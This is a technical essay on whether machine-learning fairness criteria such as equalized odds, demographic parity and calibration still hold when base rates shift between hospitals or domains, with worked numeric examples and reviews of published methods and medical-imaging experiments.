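Suppose the two hospitals from the earlier example use a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups.

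| | Site 1, group a | Site 1, group b | Site 2, group a | Site 2, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate | 38% | 38% | 50% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 63% | 80% | 50% |

Equalized odds holds at both sites. Demographic parity and predictive parity hold at site 1 but fail at site 2, although the model is the same. Each group at site 2 has 1,000 patients. The model misses 100 ill patients in group a and 40 in group b, and it raises 100 false alarms in group a and 160 in group b.

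Whether this is fair depends on whether one takes the patient's position or the doctor's. An ill patient has an 80% chance of being found, whatever the group or hospital. But a doctor who follows up the positive results at site 2 will find disease in four out of five of those patients in group a and only half in group b. Some people prefer calibration to equal error rates mainly because the doctor doesn't know who is ill and can act only on the prediction.

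A change in the base rate also affects the acceptance rate and predictive value differently. For this classifier, each extra percentage point of base rate adds 0.6 points to the acceptance rate, whatever the starting base rate. Predictive value rises fastest when the disease is rare. It goes from 3.9% to 7.5% when the base rate rises from 1% to 2%, but only from 80% to 80.6% when the base rate rises from 50% to 51%.

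### When demographic parity can survive the move

A base-rate change needn't destroy demographic parity, because the groups' acceptance rates might move together. Asiaee and Aryan prove that this takes a coincidence. Let J_a = TPR_a − FPR_a, which is zero for a classifier that is no better than chance in group a. The acceptance rate is then FPR_a + p_a J_a. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity at the source, where the base rates are p_a and p_b, then

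FPR_a + p_a J_a = FPR_b + p_b J_b.

If it also satisfies demographic parity at the target, where the base rates are p′_a and p′_b, then

FPR_a + p′_a J_a = FPR_b + p′_b J_b.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the false positive rates and leaves

(p′_a − p_a) J_a = (p′_b − p_b) J_b.

An uninformative classifier, with J equal to zero in both groups, satisfies this equation whatever happens to the base rates. An informative one satisfies it only if the two base-rate changes have the ratio the equation requires. If J is the same in both groups, both base rates must rise or fall by the same number of points. Between site 1 and site 2, the left side is 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 and the right side is −0.10 × 0.6 = −0.06. The difference, 18 points, is the gap in acceptance rates at site 2. Unlike Chen and colleagues' bound, the equation keeps the signs of the two changes, so it also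 shows when they cancel.

Asiaee and Aryan also remark, more loosely, that demographic parity still holds if both base rates change in the same proportion. That doesn't follow from their theorem unless the false positive rates are equal. Suppose the base rates are 40% in group a and 20% in group b, the true positive rate is 80% in both, and the false positive rates are 20% and 35%. The model then accepts 44% of each group. If both base rates halve, it accepts 32% of group a and 39.5% of group b.

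They prove a similar theorem for predictive parity but describe its condition only as a nonlinear constraint. The condition is simple when written in odds. Within a group, the odds that a positive prediction is correct equal p/(1−p) times TPR/FPR. Because TPR/FPR is fixed, predictive parity can hold in both domains only if p/(1−p) changes by the same factor in each group. Between site 1 and site 2, these odds more than double in group a and fall by about 40% in group b.

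Both theorems concern a fixed classifier, but a hospital that insists on demographic parity can set new thresholds. Asiaee and Aryan offer a correction algorithm that does this using unlabeled data from the target. One could also decide that equal acceptance is the wrong aim when base rates differ. Biswas and Mukherjee use proportional equality, which requires the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates to match the ratio of their base rates. This doesn't carry over either. At site 2 the ratio of base rates is 2.5, while the ratio of acceptance rates is 1.6. A classifier with equal error rates would meet proportional equality at every set of base rates only if it had no false positives.

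Asiaee and Aryan checked their predictions on synthetic data. They drew two features from normal distributions whose means depended on group and label, trained a model with base rates of 30% and 50%, and then varied the base rates in the target domain between 10% and 70%. The equalized-odds gap, the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, stayed at about 0.03 throughout. The gap in acceptance rates rose from near zero, where the base rates matched, to more than 0.2 at the largest shift. This rise followed the straight line given by their formula, and the gap in predictive value followed the predicted curve.

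This confirms the algebra and shows that the formulas work with finite samples. It can't show that real populations satisfy the assumption, because the data were built to satisfy it. The same is true of the test on census income records, which resampled people within each combination of gender and income. That test does show that nearly equal base rates don't guarantee a small acceptance gap. With target base rates of 8% and 45%, the uncorrected model had a gap of 21.6 points, and with 20% and 25% it still had a gap of 14.9 points. A 5-point difference in base rates can explain at most 5 points of that gap. The rest came from error rates that already differed between men and women.

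### Equalized odds and accuracy in new places

Enforcing equalized odds usually makes a model less accurate on data like its training data, because the model can no longer use the attribute as a clue. Two papers argue that in anti-causal tasks, it may also make the model perform better on data from other domains. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the idea that a prediction should stay the same if the attribute had been different and everything else had been left alone. They prove that in anti-causal tasks, every predictor with this property satisfies equalized odds, because it can use only the part of the features that the attribute doesn't influence, and that part carries no information about the attribute among people with the same label. When the features cause the label, the property can imply demographic parity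 instead.

They also prove that, in anti-causal tasks, the most accurate predictor of this kind in the training domain is also the most accurate of this kind in any domain with the same causal structure and the same overall share of positives. Other kinds of predictor may be more accurate, because this one ignores features that the attribute influences, even when those features would help in every domain.

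In one test of the idea, Veitch and colleagues trained a language model to judge from an Amazon review whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". The attribute was whether the review was positive or negative. Positive reviews usually went with untagged products in the training data, but this association was weaker or reversed in the test sets. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the association changed. Penalizing violations of equalized odds made accuracy much steadier, but somewhat lower on data like the training set. Penalizing violations of demographic parity made the model more sensitive to swapping positive adjectives for negative ones, so the wrong penalty can increase a model's dependence on the attribute.

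A change in only a patient's sex or race is much harder to define than a change in only the tone of a review. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, avoid this problem by considering only risk, which is a model's average loss. In their example, they assume that pneumonia leaves traces in a chest X-ray that don't depend on sex, and that a model can recover these traces, called X*, from the image. They consider all target domains in which the overall share of positives stays fixed while the dependence between sex and pneumonia varies freely.

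Their first proposition is that a model that satisfies equalized odds in training has the same risk in all these domains. They use the strict version, which applies to the whole score. Let R_ay be the average loss among members of group a with label y. The risk in any domain is

risk = Σ_y P(Y=y) [P(A=a | Y=y) R_ay + P(A=b | Y=y) R_by].

Only the weights P(A | Y) change between domains. If the model satisfies equalized odds, R_ay equals R_by for each label, so changing the weights does not change the risk. For a binary classifier judged by its error rate, equalized odds is also necessary for constant risk. The weights among the ill and among the healthy can vary separately, so the risk stays constant only if the groups have equal miss rates and equal false alarm rates.

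A classifier's overall error rate can change when the share of positives changes. The shadow classifier satisfies equalized odds at both sites, but it misclassifies 13% of patients at site 1 and 13.5% at site 2, because more patients are ill at site 2 and it misclassifies ill patients more often than healthy ones.

The second proposition shows that, among models whose risk is the same in every domain, the best one predicts the probability of pneumonia from X* alone. This model also satisfies equalized odds. In an ideal domain where sex and pneumonia are unrelated, X* contains everything in the image that helps to predict pneumonia, so no model can have lower risk there. If another model with constant risk had lower risk in any domain, it would also have lower risk in the ideal domain, which is impossible. A model free to use sex can still be more accurate at the training hospital. Makar and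 D'Amour conclude that the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends on which domains one considers.

According to the third proposition, this best model violates demographic parity wherever sex and pneumonia are related. Its average score is higher among the ill than among the healthy, so it is also higher for the sex with the higher rate of pneumonia. A hospital that enforces demographic parity therefore has to give up the model that transfers best to new domains.

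### Pneumonia and sex in chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour tested these results on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, using 21,232 studies in which the patient had either pneumonia or no abnormal finding. They left out many of the healthy women to build a training set in which 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. These figures imply a pneumonia base rate of 79% for women and 5% for men. In each of six test sets, 30% of patients still had pneumonia, but the share of women among patients with pneumonia and the share of men among healthy patients were both set to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%. At 10%, the base rates are reversed, with 5% for women and 79% for men.

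They trained the same kind of neural network in four ways:

- The first had no fairness penalty.
- The second had a penalty for differences between the network's internal representations of women and men, computed separately among ill and healthy patients. This enforces equalized odds directly.
- The third computed the penalty over all patients at once, which enforces demographic parity.
- The fourth did the same after weighting patients so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated. An ill man counted 6.6 times and an ill woman 0.38 times. This aims at the best model with constant risk, and so at equalized odds indirectly.

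The network without a penalty ranked patients best when the test set resembled the training set, but its performance fell fastest as the two diverged. It learned to use sex as a sign of pneumonia, while the demographic-parity network learned the opposite dependence on sex. The demographic-parity network came closer to demographic parity than the weighted network did, but its risk varied more between test sets. The weighted network did worse than the first two on test sets similar to the training data and best on those least like it. It also came closer to equalized odds than the network trained directly for equalized odds.

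Makar and D'Amour attribute that last result to small numbers. The networks learned from 64 images at a time, and a typical batch contained only about two men with pneumonia, too few for a reliable comparison with the ill women. The weighted penalty doesn't split the batch by label, but its large weights can be unstable too. Makar and D'Amour suggest choosing between the methods by comparing the size of each penalty on training and validation data.

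The experiment supports the three propositions, but it creates its domains by resampling one collection of images by sex and label, so P(X | Y, A) is the same in all of them, as in Asiaee and Aryan's tests. The task also may not be anti-causal. CheXpert's labels come from radiologists' reports, and Castro and colleagues note that the causal direction is unclear for such labels. A radiologist may write the report from the image alone or may also use blood tests and other results.

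The dependence was also extreme, and a weaker one may leave less room for improvement. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used five medical image datasets and made disease rarer in one group by dropping half of its positive cases from training. A disease rate of 30% would fall to about 18%. On unaltered test data, networks trained to hide the sensitive attribute were little or no more accurate than ordinary ones, and a version that hid it separately within each label showed the same trend. The methods helped most when the researchers instead blurred the images of half the ill people in one group, and then only if the attribute was easy to read from the image. Jones and colleagues compared accuracy within each group, not gaps in error rates, so their results don't contradict the claim that equalized odds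 carries over. They do suggest that training for it won't always make a model more accurate in a new domain.

### Heart traces in children and adults

Makar and D'Amour point out a case that their causal diagram doesn't fit. The same heart condition can look very different on an electrocardiogram (ECG) in a child and in an adult, so no X* reflects the disease alone. They say the best model with constant risk would take a different form in such a case.

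Much of the argument survives when a disease presents differently in children and adults. The result on error rates compares ill children at one hospital with ill children at another, not with ill adults. The first proposition needs only a stable average loss for each combination of age group and label. The second proposition fails, however, and so does the claim that equalized odds does not reduce performance once other domains count. If a disease is harder to see in children, a hospital may be able to equalize the error rates only by making the model worse for adults. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) similarly argues that a disease that presents differently across groups in medical images need not be equally predictable in all of them, so a performance gap alone is a poor measure of bias.

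*Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* (Karabayir and Akbilgic, 2025) reports a test of this kind. Researchers trained a model on more than a million ECGs from adults at one US health system and applied it to adults and children at another. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it. For hearts that pump out much less blood than normal, the AUC was 0.92 in adults and 0.97 in children. For a milder reduction it was 0.76 and 0.71, and for heart failure with normal pumping it was 0.73 and 0.64. A model whose scores satisfied equalized odds in the strict sense would have equal AUCs in both age groups. However, each condition had only a few dozen positive recordings from children, and only the first difference, which favors children even though the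 model was trained on adults, is clearly larger than chance would produce.

The results for adults are a more direct test of the assumption. If P(X | Y, A) were fixed, the AUC for adults would be the same at both health systems, whatever the base rates. It fell from 0.81 to 0.76 for the milder reduction and from 0.80 to 0.73 for heart failure with normal pumping, and Karabayir and Akbilgic report both drops as statistically significant. Different base rates can't readily explain these drops, but the two systems also differed in recording software and in the racial mix of their patients, either of which could alter P(X | Y, A) for adults as a whole.

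For children, the assumption can fail because the group covers such a wide range of ages. *Pediatric Electrocardiogram in Preparticipation Screening*, a review of normal values, reports that criteria based on adults often overdiagnose a thickened heart muscle in children. Even criteria adapted to age seem of limited use, partly because the heart changes so much as a child grows. *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* describes rapid changes in the ECG from birth to young adulthood. If one hospital treats mostly newborns and another mostly teenagers, P(X | Y, A) for "children" differs between them, even if children of any given age have the same traces at both. Narrower age groups would make the assumption more plausible, but each would contain fewer ill children, so error rates would be harder to check.

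## The view that calibration carries over when base rates change

The claim that error rates carry over suits tasks in which a disease affects the features. For causal prediction, such as using smoking to predict later illness, some researchers assume that P(Y | X, A) stays the same across domains while the distribution of features within each group changes. Under this assumption, calibration within groups carries over but error rates do not.

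### Why the assumption suits causal prediction

The reasoning rests on a principle from research on causality that changing how common a cause is does not change how it works. If a city taxes cigarettes, fewer people smoke, but smoking still harms those who do. In Makar and D'Amour's example, the sensitive attribute affects people's environmental risk factors, which affect blood pressure and, through it, cardiovascular disease. A group's base rate may then differ between two hospitals only because its members live under different conditions. Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) use lending as their example in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*. One area may have fewer women among its loan applicants than another, but the researchers expect an applicant with given characteristics, including sex, to be equally likely to repay in both.

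### Two risk levels at two sites

Suppose doctors at the two sites use a questionnaire to sort patients into two risk levels. In both groups and at both sites, 90% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients later fall ill. At site 1, a quarter of each group is high-risk, which gives a base rate of 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. At site 2, half of group a and one eighth of group b are high-risk, which gives the earlier base rates of 50% and 20%. The model gives high-risk patients a score of 0.9 and low-risk patients a score of 0.1, and the doctors flag everyone with 0.9.

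| | Site 1, group a | Site 1, group b | Site 2, group a | Site 2, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Flagged | 25% | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 90% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 3.6% | 3.6% | 10% | 1.6% |

Both scores still correspond to the same risk of illness at site 2, but the model misses 50 of the 500 ill patients in group a and about 88 of the 200 in group b. Most of group b is low-risk, so a larger share of its illness occurs among people the model does not flag.

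The general argument is short. Let s(x, a) = P(Y=1 | X=x, A=a) be the score. Everyone in group a with score s has a chance s of being positive, so the average over all of them is also s:

P(Y=1 | s(X, A)=s, A=a) = E[P(Y=1 | X, A) | s(X, A)=s, A=a] = s.

How common each kind of patient is makes no difference to this average. It does affect the true positive rate. If the doctors flag the patients whose features fall in a set S_a, then

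TPR_a = Σ_{x in S_a} s(x, a) P(x | A=a) / Σ_x s(x, a) P(x | A=a),

where the second sum, over all x, is the group's base rate. When P(x | A=a) changes, the true positive rate usually changes too.

In the earlier example with stable error rates, the same change in base rates preserved equalized odds but broke predictive parity, and here it does the reverse. A hospital therefore can't tell from its new base rates alone which of its old fairness checks still applies. It also has to know whether P(X | Y, A) or P(Y | X, A) has stayed the same. Demographic parity fails at site 2 in both examples.

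Predictive parity still holds here only because everyone above the threshold has the same score. Suppose there is also a medium level with a risk of 60%, which contains 20% of each group at both sites, and the doctors flag medium-risk and high-risk patients. To keep the same base rates, 12.5% of each group must be high-risk at site 1, while 37.5% of group a and nobody in group b must be high-risk at site 2. The predictive value is then 72% in both groups at site 1, but 80% in group a and 60% in group b at site 2, even though all three scores remain calibrated.

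### Which scores stay calibrated

A score that passes a calibration test at site 1 can be miscalibrated at site 2, even if P(Y | X, A) is stable. A score of 0.30 for every patient passes the test at site 1, but at site 2 it is too low for group a and too high for group b. When a score gives high-risk and low-risk patients the same value, its calibration depends on the proportion of each. Leaving out the group can cause the same problem. If two groups have different risks at the same feature values, a score based on the features alone averages over the groups, and it becomes miscalibrated when their proportions change.

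P(Y=1 | X, A) is the score that carries over, and ordinary training can come close to it. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, bound the calibration gap, the average distance between people's scores and the true share of positives among members of their group with that score. If the model's mean squared error exceeds that of P(Y=1 | X, A) by ε, the gap is at most 4√ε overall and at most 2√(ε / P(A=a)) within group a. For example, if ε is 0.0001, the gap is at most 4 percentage points overall and at most 6.3 in a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

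They also trained a logistic regression on 48,842 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. It was close to calibrated by gender and by race, and only slightly less so when they withheld the group variable. Because the test records came from the same population as the training records, the result shows that ordinary training can produce a score that is close to calibrated within groups, but not that the score would stay calibrated in a different population.

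A model can also carry over to some populations without matching P(Y | X, A) everywhere. Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated on many overlapping groups at once, such as all groups defined by simple rules on the features. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a transfer result for models that predict quantiles of an outcome. Suppose the model's average error at the source stays below α under every weighting h(X) in some family. If reweighting the source by one of these h gives the target's mix of features, the average error at the target is below α divided by the source average of h. Reweighting site 1's group a to match site 2's takes weights of 1 for high-risk patients and 1/3 for low-risk ones. These weights average 0.5 over site 1's group a, so the bound doubles to 2α.

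### Invariant learning

Real records mix features that have a stable relation to the label with features that don't. Invariant learning is a search for the stable ones. Engineers divide the training data into environments, such as hospitals, and look for a representation Φ(X) that satisfies

E[Y | Φ(X)=h, environment 1] = E[Y | Φ(X)=h, environment 2]

for every value h and every pair of environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, point out that this matches a fairness condition. If the environments are demographic groups and Φ(X) is a single score, the equation requires a score to go with the same share of positives in every group. That is sufficiency, the looser form of calibration. They observe that the penalty used in invariant risk minimization, a prominent method of this kind, then reduces violations of sufficiency. *Bridging Distribution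 Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, also links sufficiency to changes of environment by treating the protected attribute as the environment.

Invariance across hospitals doesn't guarantee calibration across groups. A score could correspond to the same average risk at every hospital and still overstate one group's risk at all of them. An engineer who wants both properties could treat each combination of hospital and group as an environment. The two hospitals and two groups then give four environments, and the high-risk level means a 90% risk in each.

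Often nobody has recorded which environments matter. Creager and colleagues' method, EIIL, starts with an ordinary model and splits the training data in two so that examples with the same model output have labels that differ as much as possible between the parts. If the model relies on a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, the split tends to separate the cases where the shortcut works from those where it fails. The two parts then serve as environments for training an invariant learner. The method can fail if the ordinary model doesn't rely on the shortcut, because the split then doesn't expose it.

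Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, describe a training method and prove that, under two conditions, its predictor is calibrated in every environment, including those absent from training. The method applies two tests to each representation of the features. For every function in a chosen class, the average product of the function and the label must be the same in all training environments, and so must the function's average square. FAIRM then picks the most accurate predictor among the representations that pass. The first condition is that the training environments are diverse enough that any representation that would fail a test in some environment already fails it in training. The second is that the model class can express the true average label given the features. Ordinary training and training for the worst-off environment have no such guarantee.

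These tests are stricter than calibration requires. At site 1, 22.5% of each group is both high-risk and ill, compared with 45% of group a and 11% of group b at site 2. FAIRM would therefore reject the risk level, although its meaning never changes. Li and Zhang compare FAIRM with a rival method that requires only that the average label given the features be the same in every environment, seen or unseen, and they prove that the rival is also calibrated. FAIRM's extra tests give it a lower worst-case squared error. One of their conditions for FAIRM to have a solution is that the average label is the same in every environment. If the groups are the environments, the base rates at site 2 violate this condition.

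### Choosing features from a causal diagram

Engineers can also use causal knowledge to choose stable features. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, draw a causal diagram with a variable C for the domain and arrows from C to whatever differs between domains. They then look for a set of features S such that, given S, the domain carries no further information about the label.

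In their example, a model detects flu from exposure risk, age group and temperature. The sites differ in how many children they see and in whether patients or clinicians take the temperature. Temperature is an effect of flu, and a reading means different things at different sites, so the method drops it and keeps exposure and age. In simulations, a model with all three features became less accurate as the sites moved apart. A model with the two stable features stayed accurate but violated equalized odds by more. Adding a fairness constraint on only the source data kept the model accurate and close to equalized odds at the new sites. When the sites differed little, dropping temperature reduced accuracy and brought little benefit.

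A constraint enforced at the source holds at the target only under a second condition. P(S | Y, A) must be the same in both domains for equalized odds, and P(S | A) must be the same for demographic parity. If group membership is among the chosen features, as age is here, the two conditions together fix each group's base rate, unless prediction is perfect. The method can therefore keep a model fair when the age mix or the thermometer changes, but not when the dependence between age and flu changes. In the example with two risk levels, no set of features meets both conditions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not cover changes in the direct causes of the outcome, and in such cases their algorithm returns no model.

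Their medical test has the same limits. To predict acute kidney injury, they split a public database of critical-care records for about 24,000 patients into a source and a target. They removed half of the women from the source at random and deleted the result of one blood test from half of the target records. Apart from chance, neither change affects the base rate of kidney injury among women or among men. Models that did not use the blood test performed better on the target, and a fairness constraint then cut the violation of equalized odds by 47% while lowering a measure of predictive performance by 0.8%.

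### Training for the worst case

If the features change within groups, equalizing true positive rates requires data from the target. Rezaei and colleagues assume that engineers know the features and groups of people in the target, but not their labels. The standard remedy is to weight each person in the source by how much more common their features are in the target than in the source. For site 2, high-risk patients in group a would get a weight of 2, and low-risk ones a weight of two thirds. But with many features, a few people can get very large weights, which makes the result unreliable.

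Rezaei and colleagues instead train the model as a game between a predictor and an adversary. The predictor gives each person in the target a probability, and the adversary chooses label probabilities that make the predictor as inaccurate and unfair as possible. The adversary's choices must agree with statistics from the source and with an estimate of how many positives each group has in the target. In the earlier method this one builds on, scores move toward 50% for kinds of people who are common in the target but rare in the source. This protects against large errors, but the scores are miscalibrated if the true risk for these people is 10%.

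The researchers tested the method on four public datasets on reoffending, credit, drug use and heart rhythm, with three strengths of shift in each. It had the smallest gap in true positive rates in 10 of the 12 settings, and in four of those it was also at least as accurate as the best alternative. They created the shifts by sampling people according to their features and group, so P(Y | X, A) was stable by design.

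### Predictions that ignore the attribute's influence

Veitch and colleagues reach a different answer for causal prediction because they require that a prediction stay the same if the attribute had been different. In their example, a model uses the text of a product review to predict whether readers will vote it helpful, and the attribute is whether the review is positive. Positivity and helpfulness may be related through a common cause. For example, people who buy books may write happier reviews and also vote more generously. In that case, every predictor that meets the requirement satisfies demographic parity. If the relation comes only from how the reviews were selected, and the parts of the text that sentiment influences add no information about helpfulness, every such predictor satisfies equalized odds instead. Knowing that the features cause the label is therefore not enough to choose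 between demographic parity and equalized odds.

A test of the common-cause version required different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful, which created an association between sentiment and helpfulness. An ordinary language model did worse than chance on a test set where that association was reversed. Penalizing violations of demographic parity made accuracy steadier across test sets, though somewhat lower on data like the training set. But the penalty enforces only a consequence of counterfactual invariance, and *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that meeting such independence conditions doesn't bound how much a prediction would change if the attribute changed.

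In medicine, this approach can discard the most useful features. If belonging to group a makes people high-risk, the prediction isn't allowed to use the risk level. In the example, no other features remain, so every patient gets the same score. Demographic parity then holds at both sites, but the model can't identify which patients will fall ill. A doctor who wants to offer treatment to high-risk patients has good reason to prefer the calibrated score.

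### Causes that nobody recorded

P(Y | X, A) is stable only if the features capture the causes that differ between places. Suppose some low-risk patients work with a harmful dust that the questionnaire doesn't cover. Their risk is 45%, compared with 5% for the other low-risk patients. At site 1, one in eight low-risk patients is exposed to the dust, so the average risk is 10%. At a third hospital, near a factory that employs mainly people from group b, three in eight of group b's low-risk patients are exposed. Their average risk is 20%, but the model still gives them a score of 0.1. Adding the group to the model doesn't help, because both groups are exposed at the same rate at site 1. Collecting more questionnaires at the third hospital doesn't help either, because the answers look the same.

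Veitch and colleagues avoid this problem by assumption in their guarantee for causal prediction with a hidden common cause. They assume that the overall share of positives is fixed and that the hidden cause adds to the outcome without altering the effect of the features. They note that if it does alter that effect, the relation between features and label can differ in every domain, and learning for a new domain becomes impossible.

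Defenders of this view can collect more features or train on more varied hospitals. If one of the training hospitals stood near such a factory, an invariant learner could detect that the low-risk level doesn't mean the same thing at every hospital. Singh and colleagues recommend assuming only the independences in the causal diagram that experts can support, so that the algorithm returns no model instead of an unfair one. They also point out that, of their assumptions, only the demographic-parity condition can be tested without labels from the target domain.

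### The same score, unequal errors

Even if the assumption holds exactly, an ill patient in group b at site 2 has a 44% chance of going unnoticed, compared with 10% in group a. Liu and colleagues prove that more data can't remove such differences. They measure how far each group's average score, among the ill and among the healthy, lies from the average for all ill or all healthy people. For the ideal score P(Y=1 | X, A), the average distance is at least

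(E[Var(Y | X, A)] / Var(Y)) × E|P(Y=1 | A) − P(Y=1)|.

The first factor is the share of the variation in outcomes that nobody can predict from the features and the group, and the second is the typical distance of a group's base rate from the overall rate. At site 2 they are 0.40 and 0.15, so the bound is 5.9 points, and the actual distance is the same. In the census test, more training data reduced the violation of sufficiency but not this one. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate notion of fairness only where one would expect ordinary machine learning with enough data to be fair.

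Equalizing the detection rates at site 2 would lower the predictive value in group b from 90% to 22.5%. To find 90% of the ill patients in that group, the doctors would have to flag about 675 of its 875 low-risk patients as well, chosen at random because the model doesn't distinguish between them.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) measured similar conflicts on five datasets. The paper uses "invariance" to mean removing group information from a model, not a stable label expectation. Methods that made the groups' score distributions alike reduced the demographic-parity gap to between 1 and 5 points, but widened the gap in predictive value on four of the five datasets. On the Dutch dataset, the predictive-value gap rose from 27 points under ordinary training to 63. The 27-point gap shows that training without fairness constraints can also leave predictive values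 far apart. Methods that aligned the groups separately within each label raised the gap only to 34 points on that dataset and ranked people almost as well as ordinary training did. When the researchers changed the population, this second kind of method kept its equalized-odds gap small (5 points before and 3 after), but its demographic-parity gap grew from 1 point to 32.

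## The view that one model can be trained for any dependence

Some researchers accept that the dependence between group and label differs between domains, but still want a single classifier that is fair in all of them, including domains that supply no data in advance. A company that sells a diagnostic model, for example, can't collect labelled patient data at every hospital that might buy it. If nobody can measure the base rates beforehand, the model should not depend on them. These researchers propose training on varied data, because a classifier trained on examples of the same disease from every group and many scanners gains little from using the group or the scanner to predict the disease.

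Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures of people in kitchens. The source domain consists of photographs in which most of the men are not cooking, while the target domain consists of artworks in which most of them are. A classifier trained on the photographs may fail on the artworks because they look different, and also because it has learned to associate men with not cooking. Their method, FEDORA, is designed to prevent both failures at once.

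### How FEDORA works

FEDORA represents a domain by a style and a dependence score. For hospitals, the style might be the look of a particular scanner's images. The score is the absolute base-rate difference, so it is 0.30 at site 2.

Zhao and colleagues assume that three hidden factors generate each image. The semantic factor carries the label and takes only two values, one for each class. The sensitive factor carries the group and also takes two values. The style factor belongs to the domain. In a chest X-ray, these might be the signs of pneumonia, the visible traces of the patient's sex and the contrast of the scanner. They also assume that P(Y | X, A) is the same in every domain. (They write Z for the sensitive attribute, so the paper has P(Y | X, Z).)

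These assumptions are stronger than they look, and they remove most of the conflict between the two previous views. If the semantic factor has one value per class and the image reveals it, the features determine the label with certainty. A perfect classifier then exists, and both its error rates and its calibration hold at any base rates.

The first step is to train a transformation model with three encoders, networks that extract the factors from an image, and a decoder that builds an image from factors. The model learns to rebuild each image from its own factors and to recover randomly drawn factors from the images it builds with them. A small classifier learns to predict the patient's group from the sensitive factor, and other networks help train the decoder to produce realistic images. None of these training goals uses the label, so training does not force the semantic factor to encode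 it. If some signs of disease are encoded in the style factor, changing the style can remove them from an image that is still labelled "ill".

The second step trains the classifier itself, in a loop:

1. Take a batch of labelled images from the source domains and measure the classifier's error on them.
2. Build a synthetic copy of each image. The copy keeps the semantic factor and the label but gets new, randomly drawn sensitive and style factors. The small classifier reads the copy's group from its new sensitive factor.
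3. Compute an invariance penalty, which is the average difference between the predictions for each image and its copy.
4. Compute a fairness penalty, which is the demographic-parity gap among the originals plus the gap among the copies.
5. Adjust the classifier to reduce the error plus a weighted sum of the two penalties. Then raise the weight of any penalty that exceeds a set allowance, and lower the weight of any that doesn't.

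During training, an X-ray of an ill woman may be turned into an X-ray of an ill man from another scanner, and the classifier is penalized if its prediction changes.

Zhao and colleagues also bound the parity gap in an unseen target domain:

gap(target) ≤ average gap(sources) + √2 min D(target, source) + √2 max D(source, source′).

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the joint distributions of X, A and Y, which is zero when two domains are identical. The minimum is the distance from the target to its nearest source, and the maximum is the distance between the two sources furthest apart. Zhao and colleagues point out that training can't control the middle term, which depends on the unseen target. As written, the last term is also a property of the data, so training the classifier doesn't reduce it.

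The constants in this bound are also too small. Suppose that two source hospitals are identical to site 1 and the target is site 2. The shadow classifier has no parity gap at the sources, and D between the sites is 0.118, so the bound is 17 points, but the actual gap is 21 points. The paper writes the parity gap as the average of a quantity that runs from −2 to 2 when the groups are of equal size, and the bound doesn't account for that range. Multiplying both distances by 4 is enough to correct the bound for equal groups, but it raises the limit for site 2 to 67 points.

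### Can a useful classifier meet parity everywhere?

FEDORA's definition of a fair, invariant classifier makes two demands. The prediction must stay the same when the sensitive and style factors change, and the parity gap must be zero in every domain. The first demand means that the prediction can depend only on the semantic factor. Let v₁ be the score the classifier gives to ill patients and v₀ the score it gives to healthy ones. In a group with base rate p, the average score is v₀ + p(v₁ − v₀), so

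parity gap = |v₁ − v₀| × |p_a − p_b|.

The last factor is the domain's dependence score. Wherever that score is above zero, the gap can vanish only if v₁ = v₀, meaning the classifier gives everyone the same score. Under the paper's assumptions, the two demands therefore rule out every classifier that responds to the disease, unless all domains have equal base rates, in which case there is no dependence shift.

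Real classifiers make mistakes, but mistakes don't by themselves remove the gap. If the features a classifier uses depend on the group only through the label, the gap is (TPR − FPR) times the base-rate difference, as it is for the shadow classifier. Zhao and colleagues prove that the best value their algorithm can reach approaches that of the strict problem as the allowances shrink, the network becomes more flexible and the data grow. If the sources have unequal base rates, that limit is the error of a constant classifier.

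The synthetic copies don't remove the conflict. Zhao and colleagues describe the dependence in the synthetic domains as arbitrary, but the algorithm draws each new sensitive factor without regard to the label, so on average the two groups of copies have equal base rates. Training therefore adds many hospitals like site 1 and, except by chance, none like site 2. The fairness penalty also still includes the originals, which keep the sources' dependence.

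Chance also affects the penalty because it uses the absolute gap in each batch. Zhao and colleagues used batches of 64 on two of their datasets. With 32 people from each group and a base rate of 30% in both, a perfect classifier would average a gap of about 9 points from sampling alone. Zhao and colleagues allow 2.5 points for the originals and copies together.

That allowance is too small for a useful classifier at site 2. Their relaxed problem splits it evenly, so each gap may be at most 1.25 points. With a dependence of 0.30, TPR − FPR could be at most about 0.04, so a classifier that detects 80% of ill people would have to raise a false alarm for about 76% of healthy people. Even if the originals could use the whole allowance, the false alarm rate would be about 72%.

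A classifier could satisfy the penalty and still violate demographic parity, because the penalty applies to scores, not to yes-or-no decisions. It could give every ill patient a score of 0.52 and every healthy patient 0.48. At site 2, the groups' average scores would then differ by only 1.2 points, which is within the allowance, and redrawing the other factors would change nothing. But with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would mark exactly the ill patients as positive, violating demographic parity by 30 points.

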